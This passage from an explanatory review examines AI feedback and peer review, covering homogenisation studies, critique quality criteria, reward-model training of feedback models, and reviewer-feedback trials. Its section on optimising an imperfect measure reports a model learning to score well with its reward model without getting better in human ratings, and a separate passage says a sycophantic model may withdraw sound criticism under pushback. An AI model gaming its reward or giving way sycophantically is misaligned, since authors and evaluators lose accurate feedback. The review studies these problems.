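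The other common method represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number shows how much a story is about the sea and the second how much it is about family. Ana's story is (5, 0), Ben's is (3, 4) and Chloe's is (0, 5). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

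similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three stories. The similarity between Ana's story and Ben's is therefore (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 25, or 0.6. Suppose an AI editor suggests giving Ana's lonely sailor a daughter, and the revised story's vector is (4, 3).

| Pair | Before Ana's revision | After |
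|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The daughter may have improved Ana's story. Only someone who reads all three stories would notice the loss of variety.

By the same calculation, human reviews of different ICLR papers had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.55 for Claude's reviews and 0.65 for GPT-5.1's. The gap was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews the conference actually received in 2026. Those that a detector classed as fully AI-generated averaged 0.486, and the rest averaged 0.467. Reviewers use different models and prompts, and some of the reviews not classed as fully AI-generated also had AI help. Similarity scores also depend on the program that produces the vectors and reflect wording as well as ideas, so they are hard to compare across studies.

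### Several reviewers, fewer different points

Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of a paper repeat each other far more often than two human reviewers do. Real conference panels may mix human, AI-assisted and AI-written reviews, and *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) examined whether their criticism has become less varied. The study used GPT-6 Luna to extract the criticisms from nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews and group those that described the same problem. It measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the review that lists fewer.

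| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Average overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Different criticisms from three reviewers | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New criticisms from the third reviewer | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The overlap nearly doubled in a year, but the third reviewer still added more than five new points, only about two-thirds of a point fewer than the year before.

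AI probably explains part of the change. In 2026 and 2027, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording can't account for most of this gap, because when a model rewrote pairs of older human reviews but kept their substance, the measured overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

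The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the repetition, because reviewers chose whether to use it. Those who rely on AI may be busier or less expert, and more likely to make the obvious points anyway. The detector also flagged 39.5% of reviews that people wrote and a model only polished. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from AI and written them up themselves, which a detector would miss.

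Training new AI reviewers on AI-written reviews could further reduce the variety of reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), such training made ratings less varied and reviews more similar, both for the same paper and across papers. The experiment covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. AI systems also differ in how much their reviews vary. On the diversity measure in *ScholarPeer* (2026), human committees scored 0.43, the best AI system 0.31, and models fine-tuned for reviewing only 0.01 to 0.02.

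### Proposals that resemble last year's winners

The largest study of homogenisation in grant writing, *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal PNAS in August 2026. It covered about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large US universities, and about 131,000 public awards. All were submitted to or funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the NIH from 2021 to 2025.

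The researchers estimated how much AI had contributed to each abstract by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts. They then measured each abstract's average distance from the abstracts of proposals that the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the results so that a low rank means a proposal closely resembles recent winners.

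The table compares high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) with low involvement (the 25th).

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| A proposal's chance of funding | No significant difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications from an award | No significant difference | About 5% more |

Most of the extra NIH publications were not highly cited. The confidential proposals with more AI involvement were also less distinctive, so the pattern is present before funders make their choice.

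The study found only an association, although the headlines of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) and Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* both describe cause and effect. It compared proposals by the same researcher, which rules out simple explanations such as conventional scientists using more AI. But researchers choose when to use AI, and someone might write an adventurous proposal alone and let AI draft a safe follow-up to earlier work. The follow-up would be less distinctive because of its subject, and it might also have a better chance at the NIH, where Qian speculates that reviewers may favour incremental, clearly feasible projects.

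Qian and colleagues also tested whether AI wording alone could produce the result. The GPT-3.5 versions of the 2021 abstracts were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the convergence seems to involve the content of proposals. However, they measured distance from past awards, so they would not have detected rewritten abstracts becoming more like one another without moving closer to last year's winners.

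The study provides little evidence about AI critique because it identifies AI use from the vocabulary of an abstract. An applicant who asked a model for criticism and then revised the proposal by hand would count as having used little or no AI.

### When AI supplies the ideas or the prose

Experiments can show causes because the researchers decide who gets AI help. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories by writers who could get five ideas as 8.1% more novel than stories by people working alone, and less creative writers gained the most.

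Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. Each story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but readers get a narrower choice.

The loss of variety can depend on the type of model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT significantly reduced variety, although both models contributed similar amounts of text. Training on human feedback, which can teach a model to flatter, may therefore also make its suggestions more uniform.

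The loss of variety also depends on how much of the work AI does. In *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT.

| How the students worked | Average similarity between stories |
|---|---|
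| Alone, on the first day | 0.647 |
| Students planned the story, AI drafted and edited it | 0.710 |
| Students and AI collaborated at every stage | 0.743 |
| AI did everything, students accepted or rejected its work | 0.779 |

The comparison with the first day is less reliable, because by the second day the students had practised and may have approached the task differently. But students were randomly assigned to the three AI groups, so the differences between those groups are good evidence that leaving the planning to people preserves some variety.

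AI suggestions can also reduce cultural differences in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote it.

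*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated reviewing from the other stages of writing. Each story passed along a chain in which one contributor planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. All-AI chains produced stories that readers found more creative than those from all-human chains, but that were less varied. The researchers then assigned people to one role and AI to the rest.

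Human planners and human revisers increased variety much more than human writers or reviewers did. Human revisers also made the stories less creative, while human planners kept them as creative as the all-AI ones. This suggests that criticism has less influence on variety than planning or revising does, at least when an AI decides how to act on the criticism. But the experiment didn't test having AI review a story while people do everything else, which is the usual situation when an author asks AI for a critique.

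### Same comments, different revisers

The clearest evidence that commenting and rewriting have different effects comes from 86 student essays about self-driving cars. In 2021, the students wrote the essays and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to revise. The students had made small changes that moved the essays in many directions. Even when prompted to make minimal edits, the models changed the essays more and moved them in a common direction.

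The comments were the same in both cases, so the difference came from who did the revising. An author who asks AI to "apply these notes" risks losing more than one who reads the notes and decides what to change. The experiment included no AI comments, so it can't show whether they are as harmless as the expert's.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The essays of those who had it write much of the text clustered tightly, away from the human essays. People who used it only for advice or information, or hardly at all, wrote essays about as varied as the control group's.

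This result is less reassuring about AI critique than it looks, because the participants chose how to use the model. Those with strong opinions may have been less willing to let it write for them. The light-use group also seems to include twelve people who didn't use the model to write their essays at all. Their essays would resemble the control group's whatever effect AI advice had on the others.

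Chen and Chan's *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (2024) randomly assigned people to write advertisements without AI, with AI as a ghostwriter, or with AI as a "sounding board" that commented on their drafts. Comments helped non-experts write better advertisements, as measured by clicks on social media. Ghostwriting gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), the ghostwritten advertisements were also the most alike, and people revised them less.

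Even so, comments made the non-experts' advertisements more like the experts', which may benefit beginners. Many writers can also achieve an advertisement's clear purpose in similar ways, but a novel that resembles other good novels may have lost its main attraction.

Combining AI criticism with AI rewriting seems to make manuscripts more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* had models rewrite the 60 ICLR papers using AI reviews, without human supervision. The average similarity between papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The experiment didn't test what happens when authors respond to the reviews themselves, so it can't separate the effect of the criticism from that of the rewriting.

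### Writers who never see one another's revisions

In *LLM Review* (January 2026), Li, Song and colleagues tried to preserve variety by controlling what writers see. The writers were language models, mainly a small version of Llama 3.2. Three copies with different assigned personalities each wrote a science-fiction story of about 300 words, criticised one another's drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers compared this method with a single model and with groups that used a teacher, a debate or an open discussion.

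The private revisions scored highest for quality and novelty, but they barely beat open discussion on novelty (0.441 against 0.435; a single model scored 0.345). The novelty score is the distance between a story and the most similar passages in 1,003 classic science-fiction novels. It doesn't measure how much the new stories differ from one another, so they could all be far from the classics and still be alike. A story can also score well by being strange or incoherent.

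GPT-4o provided the quality scores. Nine students rated the stories from the private-revision method and broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but they didn't rate stories from the other methods, so no human ratings confirm the method's advantage. The idea could still work in a writers' group, where members exchange comments but keep their new drafts to themselves, though results from small models with assigned personalities can't establish how human authors would respond.

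### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would start with several hundred authors who had each drafted a short story. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups, which would receive comments from AI, comments from professional editors, a complete AI rewrite, or no help. Authors in every group except the one given AI rewrites would revise their own stories, and software would record any text they pasted in. The AI and the editors would have the same instructions and length limit.

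Part of this design has already worked in a classroom. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) randomly assigned 354 economics students to receive comments that teaching assistants wrote either alone or with AI suggestions. Students produced better revisions when the assistants had AI help. But the assistants could edit or reject the suggestions, and the trial was designed to measure essay quality, not variety.

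In the proposed experiment, other editors would judge whether each story had improved, without knowing which group it came from. Researchers would use vectors to measure how similar the stories in each group were before and after revision. They would also ask readers to sort the stories by voice, theme and plot, because vectors may miss differences that matter in fiction. Correcting the spelling and grammar of every draft beforehand would stop routine corrections from counting as lost variety.

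Many editors would have to take part, since one editor with strong tastes could make a hundred stories more alike without any help from AI. The analysis would also have to account for pairs that share a story. A hundred stories form 4,950 pairs, but they come from only a hundred authors, so treating every pair as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

If stories rewritten by AI grew more alike but stories revised by their authors after AI comments did not, authors could use AI critiques without much worry about sameness, provided they did the revising. If both groups converged equally, the AI's advice would be making the stories more alike, even when authors wrote every word themselves. The stories might also improve as they grew more alike. An author would probably accept that, but a magazine editor who needs ten different stories for an issue might not.

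## What good critique requires and how systems are built to provide it

Most of the flaws researchers have found in AI reviews violate one of a few requirements that also apply to human critics. The table gives a test for each requirement.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| True of the text | Find the passage. If the comment claims that something is missing, search the whole manuscript for it. |
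| Specific | Try the comment on a different manuscript. It should no longer make sense. |
| Supported by quotation | Check that the quoted words are in the manuscript and that they show the problem. |
| Ordered by severity | Suppose the author has time to fix only one thing. It should come first. |
| Actionable | Ask the author what they would do next. They should have an answer. |
| Faithful to the author's aim and the field's norms | Ask the author what they were aiming for, and look at how respected work of the same kind handles the point. |
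| Open about uncertainty | Count how many of the points marked as certain hold up. Nearly all of them should. |
| Praise only where earned | Damage the thing that the reviewer praised and ask for a new review. The praise should disappear. |

A comment can pass some of these tests and fail others. In an example from Stahl and colleagues, a couple finds a stray dog, advertises for its owner, gets no answer and keeps the dog. A model objected that it was unclear why the couple would post an advertisement if they were going to keep the dog. The objection is specific to the story but false, because the story makes clear that they were looking for the owner. A comment can also be wrong when it quotes the paper accurately, as happened in the AI review that wrongly criticised the air-pollution paper.

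In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) derive a similar list from research on teaching and on explaining AI decisions. They add that someone should check the quality of the criteria and that authors should be able to change them. In their system, the author writes the criteria, which makes the author's aim a formal part of the critique. The author also sees why the draft received each score and accepts or rejects each suggested edit.

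In an experiment with 48 people, writing improved more with this system than with a read-only rubric or ordinary written AI feedback. All groups could accept or reject individual edits, so that feature can't explain the difference. AI judges scored the writing, but Bai and colleagues found that these scores agreed well with those of two human experts.

### Where the requirements conflict

The most actionable comment on a weak sentence is a rewrite of it, but an author who pastes in the rewrite replaces their own voice with the critic's. This matters little when correcting a spelling mistake or a line of code. In fiction, a critic can instead identify the passage that needs work, describe the effect it should have, and leave the wording to the author.

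Some true criticisms are about a missing passage, which can't be quoted. The critic can instead quote the text where the passage belongs and list the sections they searched. A possible fatal error in a proof should come first in the critique even if the critic is only half sure of it, but it should probably be phrased as a question.

An author's aim can conflict with the field's norms, since some authors break conventions on purpose and some conventions are bad. If critics name the standard they are applying, the author can decide whether to accept it.

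### A weak comment and a better one

Take an invented story about Marta, who owns a failing bakery. She swears that her brother Ilya will never sell a loaf there, but on the last page she gives him the keys. An AI reviewer might write:

> This is a beautifully written and moving story! The ending feels a little rushed, and Marta's motivation could be clearer. Consider adding more detail to deepen the emotional impact.

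A better comment on the same problem would be:

> The biggest problem is Marta's change of heart. On page 2 she says, "I'd burn it down before he sold a loaf," but on page 11 she hands Ilya the keys, and I found nothing in between that explains it. If you want readers to believe her, they need to see her notice something about him. He scrapes the burnt trays on page 8 without being asked, and she is in the room, so that may be the place. I may have missed a hint. If you want her decision to stay mysterious, the scene can stay as it is. The quarrel at the till works well because neither of them mentions the money.

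The first comment would fit thousands of stories. The author could quickly prove the second wrong by pointing to a hint or explaining that the mystery is deliberate. The second also leaves Marta's reaction for the author to write. An even more actionable comment might supply the line "She saw then that he had changed," which would fix the problem but be dull.

### Training a model to give better feedback

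In September 2026, Stahl and colleagues tried to train small open models to give critique with three of these qualities, which they call priority (addressing the story's most critical problem), specificity and actionability.

They first needed an automatic way to score feedback. They took the 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated for *Help Me Write a Story* and trained three reward models to predict the ratings, one for each quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then repeated four steps:

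1. The model writes eight pieces of feedback on the same story.
2. The reward models score each piece for priority, specificity and actionability, and the program averages the three scores.
3. The program compares each average with the mean of the group.
4. Training makes the feedback that scored above the mean more likely and the feedback below it less likely.

In symbols, with R as the reward for one piece of feedback:

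R = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3

advantage = (R − group mean of R) / group standard deviation of R

The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each piece. Here is an example with three comments on the bakery story and invented scores:

| Comment | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta vows to keep Ilya out, then gives him the keys. Show what changes her mind." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1 |
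| "The quarrel at the till runs too long. Cut its last two lines." | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "The ending could have more emotional impact." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The model becomes more likely to write comments like the first and less likely to write comments like the third.

This method needs no reference answers from editors, so it can use any collection of stories. But the advantage is only relative, so if all eight pieces of feedback are poor, training still encourages the least poor. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that rewards of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same advantages as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A difference that is mostly noise can therefore change the model as much as a real one.

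The method also has no score for factual accuracy, as Stahl and colleagues acknowledge, so a false comment such as the one about the dog could earn a high reward. They also left out appropriate praise, which they could measure only on the stories from the earlier study.

#### What human raters thought

Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience each rated 600 pieces of feedback on a scale of 1 to 5. The stories came from three collections, whose average story lengths ranged from 62 to 735 words.

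| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three qualities | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Both trained versions gave better feedback overall after training, and the gains were statistically significant. Agreement among the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence for the method, because Gemma already led Gemini by 0.36 points before training. The version trained on all three qualities finished with a lead of 0.50.

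Oddly, training on actionability alone produced better priority ratings than training on all three qualities. This may be because a model has to identify a real problem before it can propose a useful repair, or because the reward model measured priority poorly.

### Optimising for an imperfect measure

Training on all three qualities raised Gemma's automatic priority score from 0.67 to 0.93 on the shortest stories, and by 0.16 to 0.17 on the other two collections. Human ratings barely changed (4.23 to 4.24), although they could have gone higher, since the version trained on actionability reached 4.45. The model had apparently learned to write feedback that the reward model scored highly, without getting better at finding the main problem.

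The reward model's predictions correlated at only 0.54 with human priority ratings in the original data, so they accounted for about 29% of the variation. With the five new raters, the correlation fell to 0.35. Both correlations may overstate how well the reward model works in training, where it has to rank eight attempts by a single model. The original feedback came from systems as different as Bloomz and GPT-4, which are probably easier to tell apart.

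Training Gemma on priority alone made the problem worse. The resulting version had the highest automatic priority score, 0.97 on the shortest stories. But when three larger models compared feedback in pairs, they ranked its feedback below the untrained Gemma's on two of the three collections. These judges are also imperfect, and they often disagreed about versions this similar.

The same problem can arise when an author revises a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, automated this process for 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and 5 narrowly accepted. An AI system edited the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper, and an AI reviewer criticised each new version without seeing the earlier ones. Scores rose over five rounds, by much more than when the system revised with the same general instructions each time.

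Because the same reviewer gave the advice and scored the results, Vats and colleagues also had a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, score the papers that had started from human reviews. Its scores rose too, so the gains were not limited to one reviewer. But AI reviewers share many preferences, which makes a second one a weaker check than a human.

The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. The second figure is low partly because the system had to keep each paper's central contribution and record a criticism as unresolved if fixing it would require a different project. Still, many human authors face similar constraints by the time they receive reviews.

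Scores can also rise without new research. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automatic, mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 ICLR papers raised their scores without adding any experiments. An author who uses an AI score to decide when a draft is finished may stop after improving only the prose.

### PeerReview Bench and CMU Paper Reviewer

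Kim and colleagues' study took scientists 469 hours, too long to repeat for every new model. To measure progress in AI reviewers, they turned the study into PeerReview Bench, an automatic benchmark based on 78 papers. It measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that pass the study's three tests, and recall, how many of the human criticisms that passed those tests the AI reviewer also makes.

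When GPT-5.4 could make 15 criticisms instead of 5, its recall rose and its precision stayed near 95%. A single figure, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It rose from 41 to 59. Stanford Reviewer scored 52, with the highest recall (45.4%) but a precision of 59.8%. A valid criticism that no human made can raise an AI reviewer's precision but not its recall.

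An AI judge decides whether each criticism passes. Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the scientists agreed with each other (85.8%). But the scientists' agreement and kappa imply that they called about 89% of these criticisms correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them about as often.

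The benchmark's precision is also much higher than the pass rates that scientists gave the same models in the original study:

| AI reviewer | Passed all three tests, according to scientists | Precision on PeerReview Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of papers, but that is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2. The AI judge seems more lenient than the scientists, especially with some models. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the judge's known faults. The benchmark ranks these three models in the same order as the scientists did, so it may be useful for comparing systems. But GPT-5.4's precision of 95% doesn't mean that a scientist would approve of 95% of its criticisms.

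#### Three remedies

Kim and colleagues also released CMU Paper Reviewer, a free tool for authors who want criticism before they submit. It addresses three of the complaints that the scientists made:

- To avoid vague advice, it pairs every criticism with a proposed edit to the manuscript or, if the author supplies the program, a code change that the author can run.
- To avoid excessive demands, it takes account of the limitations that the paper already admits when it rates severity. The author can also dispute a criticism, which the tool then defends or withdraws.
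- To avoid blaming authors for overlooking later research, it marks the dates of the works it cites and can exclude those published after a date the author chooses.

These three complaints account for 79 of the 260 comments about weaknesses. Ignorance of a field's norms and failure to notice passages in the paper account for another 91, and none of the three remedies deals with them directly. Papers seldom explain norms that everyone in the field follows, so a paper's list of limitations won't help much. Letting the author dispute a criticism could supply the missing knowledge, but a sycophantic model may withdraw a sound criticism when the author pushes back. PeerReview Bench can't detect this because it scores only the criticisms, not the argument that follows.

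### AI comments on human reviews

An AI system can also check human reviews against these requirements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach at the ICLR 2025 conference. The system, based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague comments, questions that the manuscript already answered and unprofessional remarks. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately sent them suggestions, usually three or four, which they could ignore. It did not propose new criticisms of the manuscript.

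Two copies of the model wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that was unconstructive or merely repeated what the reviewer had written. Each review cost about 50 cents.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The other 3,521 selected reviews received no suggestions, mostly because the system found nothing to fix. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's.

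The other effects were small. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate did not change significantly. Reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions.

There is less evidence that the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar report the 89% without mentioning this restriction. Updated reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the NeurIPS experiment showed that padding alone can raise a review's ratings.

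The reviewers' changes varied in value. One reviewer had objected to a mathematical assumption without saying why it mattered. After the AI's suggestion, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had worked without the assumption and asked the authors to discuss the difference. Another reviewer copied two AI-written questions word for word into the review. A third had asked how a method performed on the model Llama. When the AI pointed out that the paper already reported this, the reviewer asked for results on a newer version of Llama instead.

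The system seldom corrected misunderstandings like the third reviewer's, because Thakkar and colleagues required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage before doing so. The rule prevented false corrections, but it also meant the system mostly improved the wording of criticisms and rarely questioned whether they were true.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the AI suggestions. Of these, 78.4% intended to revise their review and 56.9% did. Several who made no changes complained that the AI had commented only on how they expressed themselves. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The group was clearly more receptive than most, since the revision rate in the full trial was less than half as high. The survey is therefore more useful for the reasons reviewers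 gave than for its percentages.

### Critic, second reader or checker

AI has three jobs in these systems. As a critic, it advises the author before submission. As a second reader, it reviews the manuscript alongside human reviewers, as GPT-5 did at AAAI, or helps one of them. As a checker, it comments on the human reviews.

| | Critic | Second reader | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the comments | The author | The editor or committee, and usually the author | The reviewer |
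| Who can dismiss a bad comment | The author | The editor or committee | The reviewer |
| Likely cost of a false comment | Wasted work or a worse draft | A wrong decision | A few minutes, or a worse review |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI as a critic. In 2024, the researchers randomly divided 31,020 preprints into two groups and emailed AI feedback to the authors in one group. Within a month, those authors had posted 0.005 more revisions per paper than the others, or about 80 extra revisions among 15,542 papers. This is a 12.55% increase, but only because revisions were rare.

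The effect is far smaller than in the ICLR trial, probably because the ICLR reviewers were already at work and could edit their text in minutes. The authors here got an unexpected email one to five months after posting their papers, and many may never have opened it. The control group got no email, so the email may have prompted some revisions simply by reminding authors of their papers. Wang and colleagues found a slight tendency towards more substantial changes, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether the papers improved.

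The increase was statistically significant for early-career authors, those with fewer influential papers, and those outside English-speaking countries, but not for their more established counterparts. AI critique may therefore help most where expert advice is hardest to get. These authors may also find it harder to recognise a false criticism, so being free to ignore bad advice may protect them less, which makes accuracy more important.

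AI is already common as a second reader, even without an official role. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) measured the effect on reviews by randomly assigning 912 reviewers at the ICML conference to a permissive policy on AI use and 1,008 to a conservative one. The main comparison covers 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, so differences between papers can't distort it. However, it includes only reviewers willing to work under either policy, and people with strong views about AI may use it differently.

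A second reader has to meet the strictest standards in judging what is wrong and how severe it is, because an editor who knows the manuscript less well than the author may act on its criticisms. A checker can be useful with less knowledge of the field. For example, it can flag "not novel" as too vague to help an author, even if it can't judge whether the criticism is true.

Using the same model to advise authors, review papers and check human reviews would remove much of the protection that each job provides. An author might revise a paper until the model found no more faults. If the model had missed one, it would then review the paper favourably and find nothing wrong with a human review that missed the same fault. Using different models would help somewhat, but AI reviewers repeat one another much more than people do, so at least one of the three jobs needs a person who reads the manuscript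 before seeing what the AI wrote.
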